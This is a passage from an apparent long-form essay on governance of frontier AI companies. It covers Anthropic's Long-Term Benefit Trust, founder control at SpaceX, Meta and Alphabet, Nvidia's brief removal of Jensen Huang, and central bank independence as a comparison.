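Zinner adds that filling one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. If whoever gives that approval can withhold it indefinitely, the trust can freely fill only three of the seven seats, which is not a majority.

Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the rule that only independent directors may sit on the nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the October filing, notes that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on that committee. The trust's power over the board therefore allows an executive to help nominate directors. The committee also receives notice of new trustees.

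### Whether the founders could abolish it

Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees and the shareholders can agree on a change. The trustees and the board could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board, after which the trustees would in effect have been agreeing with their own appointees. Finally, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, which Anthropic calls a failsafe. The required majority grows over time.

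The size of the required majority is harder to establish. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives the threshold until November 2025 as 75% of voting power, excluding Class T and non-voting preferred shares, and mentions an alternative route through separate majorities of founders and preferred shareholders. An unconfirmed figure of 85% has circulated for the period since, though the new share classes may have made it out of date. It is still worth working through because the result depends heavily on how the votes are counted.

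The founders own about 240 million Class A shares each, or 1.7 billion together. At $83 a share, a $1.5 trillion valuation implies about 18 billion shares in total. Amazon and Google hold 28% of these, and a charitable fund that Anthropic created holds about 5%, all in non-voting shares. That leaves at most 12 billion Class A shares, and the founders own about 14% of those.

| | Founders' special share left out | Special share counted at 50.1% |
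|---|---|---|
| Founders' part of the vote | 14% | 57% |
| Could they alone block a change that needs 85%? | Just short | Yes |
| Could they alone force it? | No | No |
| Part of everyone else's vote they would need | 83% | 65% |

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo 2026) reports that two charities have irrevocably given Dario Amodei the votes of their Anthropic shares. Those votes might supply the percentage point the founders otherwise lack. So under an 85% rule, the founders could probably stop other shareholders from abolishing the trust, but they could not abolish it by themselves. They could probably also stop the trustees from strengthening it, if shareholders need only an ordinary majority to approve a change agreed with the trustees.

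The founders may not need 85%, though. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that they can overrule the trust if the employees join them. If he is right, that power matters more than the percentages above.

If the four directors chosen by the trust voted to dismiss Dario Amodei, the founders could not remove those directors, because only the trust can. But if the staff sided with him, as OpenAI's staff did with Altman, founders and employees together could lawfully override the trust by voting, and the employees would not have to threaten to resign as OpenAI's did.

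The employees' role has some merit. Trustees can go wrong too, and a body that picks its own members needs some outside limit. The founders would have to win over people who understand the technology, and staff who agreed with the trustees could refuse to help. How much protection this gives depends on how willing employees are to vote against the founders who run their company, when many employees presumably own its stock. The experience at OpenAI suggests they may not be willing.

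### Who the trustees have been

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a search that lasted a year. Anthropic introduced them in 2023:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute
- Kanika Bahl, head of Evidence Action, a global health charity
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center
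- Zach Robinson, then interim head of Effective Ventures US, which housed several projects of the effective altruism movement

By late 2026 only Shah remained. Bahl and Robinson left around the time Anthropic announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Christiano, the AI alignment specialist, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

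Shah's colleagues at the end of 2026 were Ben Bernanke, Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Bernanke chaired the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 and won a Nobel prize for his research on banks and financial crises. Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment on 9 July. Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October, shared in the discovery that the universe's expansion is speeding up and advises the US government on defence and technology. The fifth seat was still vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November.

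At least nine people have therefore held the five seats in just over three years. Yearly terms make it easy to leave, and people who run large organisations have other demands on their time. But trustees who leave after a year or two may have only just learned which questions to ask.

The trustees' expertise has also shifted. Anthropic's 2023 statement listed AI safety first among the trustees' fields. The four people in office at the end of 2026 made their careers in global health, national security, economics and physics, and Mowshowitz writes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Bernanke knows how an institution behaves under political pressure, which may be as useful as technical knowledge. But none of the trustees has spent a career finding flaws in AI safety tests, so they would need advisers to check engineers' claims that a test was sound. The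 trustees have the right to ask the company for resources, which could pay for some advisers.

### Cuéllar's move

In August 2026 Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). He went directly from overseeing the company's directors to working under the chief executive they supervise.

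Nothing public suggests that he went easy on the company while he was a trustee, or that anyone offered him the job as a reward, but outsiders cannot check. Trustees own no Anthropic shares, but the chance of a senior job at a company worth more than a trillion dollars still gives them a financial interest.

A cooling-off period is a required gap between overseeing an organisation and working for it. If the trust agreement had set a two-year period, Cuéllar could not have started at Anthropic until August 2028, and the company would probably have hired somebody else. The rule would have had a larger effect while he was still a trustee. A trustee who knows that the company cannot hire him for two years after he leaves has less reason to keep its executives happy, and the public has less reason to wonder whether he did.

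Some good candidates would decline a one-year appointment that came with a two-year ban, and the trust already has trouble keeping its seats full. A milder rule would make trustees step aside from the trust's business as soon as they begin to discuss a job. That would deal with the weeks of negotiation, but a trustee can hope for an offer long before anyone makes one. The stronger rule would at least be easy to enforce, because Anthropic could promise not to hire recent trustees.

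His departure also came at a bad time. Because the trust had another vacancy, it had only three members from August until Stubbs arrived on 21 October, so two could have formed a majority. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* revealed that in those same weeks the company was asking its shareholders to give the founders voting control, which would settle who held power alongside the trust. A cooling-off period might have kept Cuéllar in his seat through the autumn, though he could still have left for a job elsewhere.

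### What the trustees do

In its October filing, Anthropic stated that trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They influence the company through the directors they choose and the advice they give. The trust appointed Narasimhan to the board in April 2026, for instance, and he and Liddell made up the board's safety and risk committee that October. Trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, particularly about AI's risks and its effects on society. The trust also contributed a closing commentary to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), a yearly review of how well the company is serving its stated purpose.

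As far as outsiders know, the trust has never removed a director. That may mean its directors have done well, or that removal is too drastic to use in an ordinary disagreement. The trustees' advice leaves little record, so it is hard to say how often they have changed a decision.

Their part in releasing a model is small. The company's own safety policy, which is easier to change than its charter, gives them a direct say in the exception that GovAI described for models that add little to existing risks. The prospectus does not make clear who has the final decision on other releases. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, said he had not seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

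If the executives decide whether to release a model, the trustees can stop a release only by persuading the directors they elected to overrule management, or by replacing them with directors who will. OpenAI's safety committee can order a halt itself. The trust could punish a board that allowed a reckless release, and the prospect of punishment may make directors careful, but the punishment would come too late if the model did serious damage in its first week.

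### Doubts about the design, and Anthropic's defence

The first doubts were about whether the trust had any power. Anthropic had said in 2023 that shareholders could override it but not how many it would take, and critics suspected that a few large investors might be enough. Later readers of the charter were somewhat reassured. In the October 2026 forum post, loops found nothing in the charter that let other shareholders overrule the trust, and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was secret. On 22 October, a Wall Street Journal report, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), still called the trust opaque.

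Four days later Anthropic published the trust agreement and the founders' agreement among the 33 exhibits to its share-sale filing. This addresses most of the complaint about secrecy, but only after three years in which the company asked the public to be reassured by a safeguard whose terms it would not disclose.

Self-selection is a harder problem. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, those trustees picked the next ones, and the company's leaders have had a chance to comment on the choices. Frazier called the choice of five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' part in choosing the first group could help preserve Anthropic's mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. A body that chooses its own members can drift towards the views of the company it oversees and come to serve that company, which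 is known as capture. This can happen without anyone intending it, because each trustee looks for colleagues who seem sensible, and people who seem sensible tend to share one's assumptions.

The first trustees also came from a small pool. Robinson ran an effective altruism organisation, and Shah had been a managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to the same movement. Later appointees have come from a wider range of careers, which is evidence against a closed circle, though the trust has lost some knowledge of AI as a result.

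Letting the trustees choose their own successors is open to objection, but a better selector is hard to find. Investors would choose trustees who cared about returns. With government appointment, the president who threatened AI companies for trying to slow down would have helped choose the people meant to let one of them slow down, even though this method sounds more democratic. Having several outside bodies each fill one seat would avoid both problems, though the trustees might then find it harder to work together.

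Anthropic argues that every form of accountability in an ordinary company pushes directors towards profit, because only shareholders can elect, remove and sue them, and directors are often paid in shares. Directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh other interests, but nobody representing the public can hold them to it. Anthropic argues that this matters more in AI than in most industries, because so much of the possible harm would fall on outsiders. It therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", one with votes but no money at stake.

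Anthropic also described the trust as an experiment, writing, "We're not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate." It justified both the gradual transfer of power and the failsafe on these grounds. This reasoning is fair, because a flawed trust that nobody could amend might do more harm than no trust. But an experiment needs some result that would count as failure, and Anthropic did not specify one in its 2023 statement.

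The design protects the company from shareholder pressure. Public investors cannot outvote the founders and have no say over the trust's four directors, and they were told this before they bought shares. Amazon and Google own more than a quarter of the company but cannot vote on general matters.

Anthropic's spending commitments and funding arrangements also create commercial pressure. Zinner reports that the company has committed itself to about $900 billion of future spending, nearly all on computing, with $70.7 billion due within a year. Several of its suppliers are also investors or lenders, and Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Zinner adds that having such rights does not show that a supplier has used them. Even so, these commitments give Anthropic strong reasons to release its next model on time, whoever elects its board. The founders feel this pressure too,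 since each held about $20 billion of stock at the offer price and would keep about $4 billion after the promised gifts.

The trust would become much more powerful once the founders leave, because there would be no founders' majority to oppose it. When the founders' special share lapses, ordinary shareholders will elect three directors and the trust will still elect four. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so that no one can replace the whole board at a single election. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. That could be decades away, or only months away if five founders quit together.

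## SpaceX, Meta and Nvidia: share structure and the removal of a chief executive

SpaceX, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, all build frontier AI systems, and none has anything like Anthropic's trust or the OpenAI Foundation. Shareholders elect their directors, but founders hold most of the votes at all three, which makes Elon Musk at SpaceX and Mark Zuckerberg at Meta very hard to dismiss. Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use to train their models, gives every share one vote. Its founder, Jensen Huang, lost his job as chief executive in November 2026 and regained it eleven days later.

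### From a tenth of the shares to half of the votes

In the most common kind of dual-class company, the public buys Class A shares with one vote each, and insiders keep Class B shares with ten votes each. A share of either class has the same claim on profits. Suppose a company has 100 shares, 70 of them Class A and 30 Class B. The founder owns 10 of the Class B shares, and early investors own the other 20. The shares carry 370 votes, and the founder has 100 of them, or 27%.

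The early investors then sell. At most of these companies, Class B shares become Class A shares when sold, which leaves 90 Class A shares and the founder's ten Class B shares. The total falls to 190 votes and she still has 100, so she gains a majority without buying any shares. Something similar happened at Facebook, now Meta, where voting power became more concentrated as early investors sold, according to *Only Elon Musk Can Fire Elon Musk From SpaceX, Filing Shows*, a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle.

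| | Total votes | Founder's part of the shares | Founder's part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 370 | 10% | 27% |
| After the early investors sell | 190 | 10% | 53% |
| If the company then issues 20 more Class A shares | 210 | 8% | 48% |
| If it issues 20 non-voting shares instead | 190 | 8% | 53% |

Shareholders normally vote on every board seat, so a bare majority of the votes can choose the whole board. A founder who owns every Class B share needs just over one-eleventh of the company, about 9.1%, to hold that majority, because each of her shares carries as many votes as ten public shares. Issuing new voting shares can reduce her below a majority, which is why some companies raise money with shares that carry no vote.

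### SpaceX

SpaceX bought Musk's AI company, xAI, in early 2026 (Gould and Ludlow, 2026, *SpaceX said to weigh dual-class IPO shares to empower Musk*). The purchase made xAI, the frontier AI developer behind the Grok models, a division of a rocket and satellite company. xAI had started as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024, as CNBC later reported.

In May 2026 SpaceX filed to sell shares to the public. Its Class B shares carry ten votes each, and the structure would give Musk 79% of the votes for 42% of the equity, according to *‘It’s crazy’* (Tully, 2026). Even with one vote per share, his 42% would win most shareholder votes when many small investors don't vote. The extra votes make him certain to win and let him sell a lot of stock without losing control.

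The filing also states that Musk "can only be removed from our board or these positions" (chief executive and chairman) by a vote of the Class B holders. *The resignation of Jensen Huang marks the end of an era* (Whitehead and Nash, 2026) puts his share of Class B at about 91.6%, so nobody can remove him unless he votes for it.

This goes further than ordinary dual-class control. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, told Reuters that boards usually decide whether to remove a chief executive, and controlling shareholders "rely on their power to replace the board". The difference could matter in an emergency, such as a new Grok model helping people break into hospitals while Musk refuses to take it offline. At an ordinary dual-class company, the directors could dismiss the chief executive that evening and appoint someone who would switch the model off. The founder could replace the directors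 afterwards, but by then the model would be offline and the public would know why. SpaceX's directors don't have that option, though they might still be able to order the shutdown by board resolution, if managers obeyed it. Governance experts told Reuters that the rule's full effect would depend on the company's founding documents.

Musk's majority also makes SpaceX a controlled company under stock exchange rules, so it does not need a majority of independent directors or independent committees to nominate directors and set pay. Anthropic used the same exemption for its nominating committee, but SpaceX has dropped more of the requirements.

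Shareholders who think the directors have failed in their duties can ordinarily bring a derivative suit, in which they sue on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. SpaceX, which moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, uses a Texas rule to limit these suits to shareholders who own at least 3% of the stock. Tully put a 3% stake at $45 billion, based on the valuation SpaceX expected in May, and by November Whitehead and Nash put it above $50 billion. Musk may be the only person who owns enough to sue, and he would usually be among the defendants. Shareholders must also take their claims to binding private arbitration, which rules out class actions in court.

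Three public pension managers in California and New York objected to these terms a week before the filing, calling them the "most management-favorable governance structure" that a company of this size had brought to US markets. They were defending investors' rights, and a lower threshold for shareholder suits would not directly help someone whose hospital lost its records to a Grok model.

In 2024 Musk said he wanted much less voting power at Tesla, his car company. He asked for about 25% of the votes, too few to let him keep control "even if I go bonkers".

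### Meta and Alphabet

According to Meta's 2025 shareholder documents, Zuckerberg, its chief executive and chairman, had about 61% of the votes with less than 14% of the shares. Outside investors have repeatedly voted for proposals to give every share one vote, and his votes have defeated the proposals each time.

Investors without a majority of votes can still put pressure on Zuckerberg. In October 2022, after Meta's shares had lost most of their value in about a year, the investment firm Altimeter publicly urged him to cut staff and limit spending on virtual worlds. Two weeks later he announced 11,000 job losses. He may have already planned the cuts, but a falling share price puts pressure on any founder by making it harder to pay staff in stock. These investors wanted lower spending, though, and it is doubtful that they would press as hard for a slower and safer release.

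At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have a little over half of the votes. Neither has a majority alone, and neither has run the company since 2019. The board can therefore dismiss the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, but if it did so against the founders' wishes, they could soon vote the directors out. Requiring two people to agree is a slightly better safeguard than relying on one, but these two are also less visible, because the public rarely hears what either of them thinks about releasing a model.

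### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's founders agreed to sell on the condition that an ethics board would oversee the technology. In 2019, Hal Hodson reported in The Economist's magazine 1843 that the two companies had signed an agreement giving this board control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. The companies never disclosed the board's members.

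DeepMind's founders wanted firmer protection and spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure. The options included a structure used by nonprofits, because the founders thought no single company should control powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks that year, and that senior Google executives would make up most of the board reviewing the ethics of DeepMind's work. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory.

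DeepMind had little to bargain with because Google owned it outright and paid for its research. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent forgave £1.1 billion of its debt that year. The founders could have resigned and taken many researchers with them, but Google would have kept the computers and the existing models.

Their best chance had come before the sale, when Google still needed their signatures. Anthropic wrote its trust into its charter before it sold shares to the public, and OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the business from the start. Researchers at xAI who wanted similar protection today would have to ask Musk for it.

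### Huang's resignation and return

Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and ran it for 33 years. He held less than 4% of the votes, so his position depended on a board he could not outvote.

On 8 November 2026 Nvidia's board announced an investigation by independent directors, citing reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang. The board said it had confidence in him and no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or company secrets. The same day, in Nvidia's *A Message to Our Company*, Huang admitted that he had been unfaithful to his wife.

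More seriously, US authorities suspected that a woman with whom he had a relationship was a Chinese spy, according to CBS News' *Timeline of a scandal*. She had become managing director of a data-centre company in Singapore in 2023. *Nvidia’s board ousted Jensen Huang for a “lack of candor”*, a commentary by Tian and two Yale colleagues (2026), describes her as the leader of a major Nvidia customer.

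The independent directors hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney, and his law firm to investigate. On 12 November Nvidia announced Huang's resignation without giving a reason. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive, and Harvey Jones became the board's first chair. Five days later Jones told investors that Huang had resigned after the disclosure of personal behaviour inconsistent with the company's code of conduct. He added that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO" (quoted in Kahl, 2026, *Nvidia's Board Had No Choice. That Is the Scandal*). According to Tian, Jones told employees the next day that the directors had also acted because of a "lack of candor", which is close to the reason OpenAI's board gave for dismissing Altman.

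Until then, the board had done roughly what textbooks recommend. On 16 November, Whitehead and Nash contrasted Nvidia, whose chief executive was still accountable to an independent board, with SpaceX and Anthropic.

On Sunday 22 November the directors met again. *Nvidia's one-man board* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump joined by phone and that, according to one source, he argued for Huang's return harder than Huang did. The directors voted unanimously to reinstate Huang. The next day, with the investigation still unfinished, Nvidia announced that the board was now satisfied with Huang's candour, and that "input from senior levels of the United States government" had left it confident that he posed no national security risk.

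It is hard to say which pressure changed the directors' minds. Trump told CNBC, "I believe my intervention was very important" (*Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang's backers*, The Business Times, 2026), but the board had other reasons to bring Huang back. Nvidia's market value had fallen more than $2.5 trillion from its peak, a petition for his return had gathered over 180,000 signatures, and some people doubted that Kress could match his technical ability (Scribner, *5 reasons Nvidia changed its mind about Jensen Huang*, 2026). The shares rose by about 30% in a day when he came back. No regulator had to decide whether he was fit for the job, although the Treasury secretary had pointed out that a bank in Nvidia's position would have lost many of its executives.

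Critics mostly blamed the directors. Peter Cohan of Babson College told the Associated Press that Huang "has seen that he can do anything he wants". Huamani and Chan (2026), in *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO*, report that four of the ten directors joined the board in the 1990s, including two early investors in the company. Nada Kakabadse, a governance scholar at Henley Business School, told them that directors stop being independent after about eight years. Long friendships may have made it easier to reinstate Huang, but the same directors had accepted his resignation eleven days earlier, so tenure can't be the whole explanation.

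I think the lack of a successor is the more useful clue, and Kahl also asks why the directors couldn't offer investors a credible alternative to the founder.

OpenAI's board had the same weakness in 2023. A board can in practice dismiss a chief executive only if staff and investors will accept a replacement, and finding one takes more than a few days.

Nvidia kept some changes after the reversal. It still has a separate chair, and a new committee of independent directors oversees national security risks and compliance with export controls. It is also looking for a chief compliance officer, who will report to a board committee. But the investigators will report their findings to directors who have already said they are satisfied. Congress has also taken an interest. Huang answered questions behind closed doors and then appeared on stage at an Nvidia conference on 2 December, according to Betz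 (2026), in *Jensen Huang makes surprise appearance at Nvidia developer conference*. The Senate had scheduled a public hearing for the next day.

### Whether founder control pays

Companies usually defend dual-class shares as a way to let founders pursue long-term plans. Outside investors may judge a company by its next few quarters, and a founder who fears them may cut research that would have paid off in ten years. By the same argument, a founder with a secure majority of votes can delay a dangerous AI model and accept the lost revenue, but that majority would also protect a founder who released the model.

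Investors seem willing to accept dual-class shares. A record 36% of new US listings in the first half of 2026 had them, according to Whitehead and Nash.

Research on company value suggests that the benefits of dual-class shares fade. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared US dual-class companies with similar companies that had one class of share. The dual-class companies were initially worth more relative to their assets, but on average this advantage disappeared within about six to nine years of listing. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, compared dual-class companies whose founders had permanent extra votes with those where the extra votes would eventually expire. Seven or more years after listing, the companies with permanent extra votes traded at a substantial discount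 to the others.

These are averages, and companies choose their own share structures, so founder control may not have caused the difference. Founders with the most exciting companies can demand the most votes, and those companies would have higher early valuations even if the votes had no effect. Alphabet and Meta also fit the theory poorly, since both became far more valuable long after the advantage should have disappeared.

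### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends the extra votes after a set time or event. Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel made the best-known case for one in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). They accept that a founder may be the best person to run a company when it lists, but her talents may matter less as the market changes. She also tends to sell shares, so she bears less of the cost of her mistakes. Because control is still valuable to her, she has little reason to give it up even when doing so would make the company worth more. They propose that the extra votes expire after, say, ten or fifteen years unless shareholders unconnected to the founder vote to extend them. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, has asked US stock exchanges to require a limit of seven years.

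Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon, in *The Problem of Sunsets* (2019), reply that any fixed number of years is arbitrary, and that a founder may act badly to protect herself as the date approaches. They prefer clauses tied to events, such as the founder's departure or the sale of most of her stake. Anthropic's special founders' share works this way, lapsing once too few founders remain. An event clause gives no protection against a founder who becomes a bad leader after twenty years but stays for another twenty.

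A ten-year clause at Meta would have expired in May 2022, and outside shareholders would then have decided whether Zuckerberg kept his voting majority. Their main complaint at the time was the cost of his virtual worlds. They might well have voted to end his control, but because they were worried about profit rather than safety.

The same problem would arise if an AI company's chief executive held back a model for six months because it might help people attack power grids, and the delay cost $10 billion in revenue. Shareholders would bear the whole cost, while most of the people who avoided a blackout would own no shares in the company. A pension fund with money in every industry would have some reason to approve, since blackouts would hurt its other holdings, but a fund that owned mainly AI stocks would have very little. Nvidia's investors bid up the shares on the day Huang returned, before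 the security investigation had finished.

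## Central banks: long terms, narrow mandates and political pressure

A central bank issues a country's money and sets the interest rate that largely determines what it costs to borrow. Politicians often want that rate to be lower than the bank's experts think wise. Since the late 1980s, most countries have given their central bankers long terms, protection from dismissal and a narrow mandate so that they can refuse. Economists have also worked out how much depends on choosing the right person and how much on the rules that bind them, more exactly than for most other offices.

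### The temptation to inflate

When interest rates fall, people and companies borrow and spend more. Output and employment rise for a year or two, and prices rise later. A government close to an election has reason to want the early benefits.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977), and then Robert Barro and David Gordon (1983), described a subtler problem, which arises even if the policymaker is honest and has no election to win. In a standard version of their model, the policymaker picks the inflation rate that makes this cost as small as possible:

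π² + λ(a(π − πe) − k)²

Inflation is π, and πe is the inflation that people expected when they agreed their wages and prices. Only the difference between the two affects output, because workers who see higher prices coming ask for higher pay. One extra point of surprise inflation raises output by a points. The policymaker would like output to be k points above its normal level, and λ is the weight given to that wish compared with keeping inflation at zero. (Real central banks usually aim for about 2%, which does not change the argument.)

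Suppose that λ is 0.5, a is 1 and k is 4, and that the policymaker has promised zero inflation. If everyone believes the promise, keeping it results in a loss of 8. Breaking it with inflation of 1.33% reduces the loss to 5.33, because the surprise raises output. But workers and companies can make the same calculation. Once they expect 1.33%, the policymaker's best choice becomes 1.78%, and once they expect 1.78%, it becomes 1.93%.

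The process stops where people expect exactly what the policymaker will choose. The cost is lowest when π + λa(a(π − πe) − k) = 0, and putting πe equal to π leaves

π = λak

which is 0.5 × 1 × 4, or 2%. By then nothing surprises anybody, so output is back at its normal level and the cost is 12. The policymaker would have done better to keep the promise, and the public would have believed it only if breaking it had been impossible. Economists call the extra inflation the inflation bias.

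Alan Blinder, an economist who was vice-chair of the US Federal Reserve in the mid-1990s, objected that the model did not describe anyone he had worked with. His colleagues were not trying to push output above the level the economy could sustain, so k was zero for them and the bias disappeared. This is a good objection to the model as a description of central bankers but a weaker one to central bank independence, because elected politicians often do want the extra output, and k may be zero at a central bank partly because politicians do not run it.

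### Changing the person or changing the incentives

Halving λ to 0.25 halves the inflation bias to 1%. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Kenneth Rogoff therefore proposed appointing someone who dislikes inflation more than the public does. This relies on selection alone, since the appointee has complete freedom and behaves differently only because of what she cares about.

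Rogoff showed that the best appointee has a λ (the weight placed on output relative to inflation) below the public's but above zero. If an oil shortage cuts output by 3%, a moderate central banker accepts some inflation to reduce the loss, while one with a λ of zero accepts none.

In *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, Carl Walsh (1995) kept the ordinary central banker but changed her incentives. His contract penalizes her for each point of inflation, through her pay or otherwise. In the example, a penalty of 4 units per point exactly cancels her temptation to inflate, and she still responds to the oil shortage as the public would wish.

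| | Usual inflation | Output lost in the oil shortage | Extra inflation in the shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary central banker (λ = 0.5) | 2% | 2% | 1 point |
| Rogoff's choice (λ = 0.25) | 1% | 2.4% | 0.6 points |
| The most extreme choice (λ = 0) | 0% | 3% | None |
| Ordinary central banker with Walsh's contract | 0% | 2% | 1 point |

In theory the contract is the better solution, but the government has to enforce it. Bennett McCallum pointed out in 1995 that a government tempted by higher output has no reason to penalise the central banker who supplies it, so the contract moves the problem from the central banker to the government.

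Rogoff's method has a matching weakness. Once the public expects low inflation, a government that appointed a strict central banker gains from replacing her, so she needs protection from the people who chose her. They also can't confidently infer λ from a candidate's record. Arthur Burns was a respected conservative economist when President Nixon made him chair of the Federal Reserve in 1970. At the swearing-in, Nixon joked that he hoped Burns would independently decide that "my views are the ones that should be followed". Inflation passed 10% while Burns was chair.

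### The Federal Reserve's rules

The Federal Reserve, or Fed, is the US central bank. Its board has seven governors, whom the president nominates and the Senate must confirm. They serve staggered fourteen-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause", a phrase the law does not define.

The law sets few qualifications for Federal Reserve governors. When choosing them, the president must consider different regions and financial, farming, industrial and commercial interests, and may not pick two from the same Federal Reserve district. Governors may not own bank shares. The law doesn't require them to know economics, so the Senate has to judge their competence.

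A Fed governor cannot seek reappointment after serving a full term, though someone who first completes a predecessor's unfinished term can still go on to a full one. The governor of the Bank of England and the members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve single eight-year terms, and judges on many constitutional courts also serve single terms. But the president picks the Fed's chair for four years, with the Senate's consent, and can offer another four, which gives a chair who wants to stay a reason to keep the president happy.

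Fed governors also face a two-year cooling-off period after leaving, during which they may not work for a bank that belongs to the Federal Reserve System. The ban does not apply to those who completed their term, which gives governors a reason to stay. Anthropic's trust has neither long terms nor a cooling-off period. Ben Bernanke, who once held a fourteen-year seat at the Fed, now holds a one-year seat on the trust.

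Governors share the power to set interest rates with the presidents of the twelve regional Federal Reserve banks. Governors have seven of the twelve votes on the Federal Open Market Committee, and regional presidents have the other five. New York's president always votes, and the rest take turns. The directors of each regional bank choose its president for a five-year term, subject to the governors' approval. A hostile majority of governors could therefore try to replace the regional presidents too. The presidents' terms were due to end in February 2026, but the governors approved reappointments early and unanimously. *The Fed just ‘Trump-proofed’ itself with a unanimous move* (Ma, 2025) described the vote as pre-empting a possible shake-up of the leadership.

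### How long it takes to win a majority

The seven members of the Federal Reserve Board serve staggered fourteen-year terms, one of which ends on 31 January of each even-numbered year. A president who takes office in January 2029 would have scheduled vacancies to fill in 2030 and 2032 and, if re-elected, in 2034 and 2036. A president relying on these vacancies would therefore need a second term to appoint a majority of the board, and would do so only in that term's final year.

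That calculation assumes governors stay for fourteen years, but very few do. Universities, banks and investment firms can pay them much more, and the chair's influence makes the other seats less attractive. If governors stay an average of T years, 7/T seats open each year.

| Average stay | Seats opening in a four-year presidency | Time until four seats have opened |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 2 | 7 to 8 years |
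| 7 years | 4 | 4 years |
| 5 years | 5 or 6 | Just under 3 years |

By mid-2014, five and a half years into his presidency, Barack Obama had appointed every serving Federal Reserve governor, although no one had broken a rule or been dismissed.

In August 2025, President Trump, who had been demanding lower interest rates, was close to having appointed a majority of the Federal Reserve Board's seven governors. He had appointed Michelle Bowman and Christopher Waller during his first term, and Adriana Kugler resigned early that month, which gave him a third seat to fill. Lisa Cook's seat would have given him a fourth, and thus a majority, but her term ran until 2038.

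### Two rulings on the same day

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court decided whether a president may dismiss two kinds of protected official. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote both majority opinions, which reached opposite conclusions.

The first case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, whose five commissioners served seven-year terms. The law let a president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democrats, telling them only that their service did not fit his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held, six to three, that this protection against removal was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent behind most independent US agencies. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the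 president, so the president must be able to remove at will anyone who exercises it. Voters can then, in his view, hold the president responsible for what officials do.

This argument about accountability is serious, because a commissioner whom nobody can dismiss for a bad decision is independent of the voters as well as the president. Roberts added that freedom from the president often makes an agency more obedient to Congress. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned of "submission, instability, and even oppression" (Fortune, 2026).

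The second case involved Cook. On 20 August 2025 the head of the federal housing finance agency, a Trump appointee, published a letter accusing her of claiming two homes as her main residence to get cheaper mortgages in 2021, before she joined the Fed. Trump posted that she "must resign, now!!!" and announced five days later that he had fired her. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the Fed's 111-year history. A district court kept her in office while she sued, and the government asked the Supreme Court to lift that order.

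In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court refused by five votes to four to let the president remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor. The majority held that she was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for responding. A social media post did not meet these requirements, though an exchange of documents would have. The president may try again to remove her after giving her this opportunity to respond.

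Roberts also discussed what counts as cause. The government had argued that any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence was enough. Cook had argued for a short list of grounds that excluded private conduct before taking office. The majority rejected both positions and required a "substantial threshold", which depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. Courts should ask whether the alleged cause implies that the governor is unfit for the post, or whether it is being used to get a "more congenial" replacement. Otherwise any past misstep could serve as a pretext, and governors would have that in mind when they voted.

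The justices did not decide whether Cook had done anything wrong, or whether the allegation, if true, would be enough.

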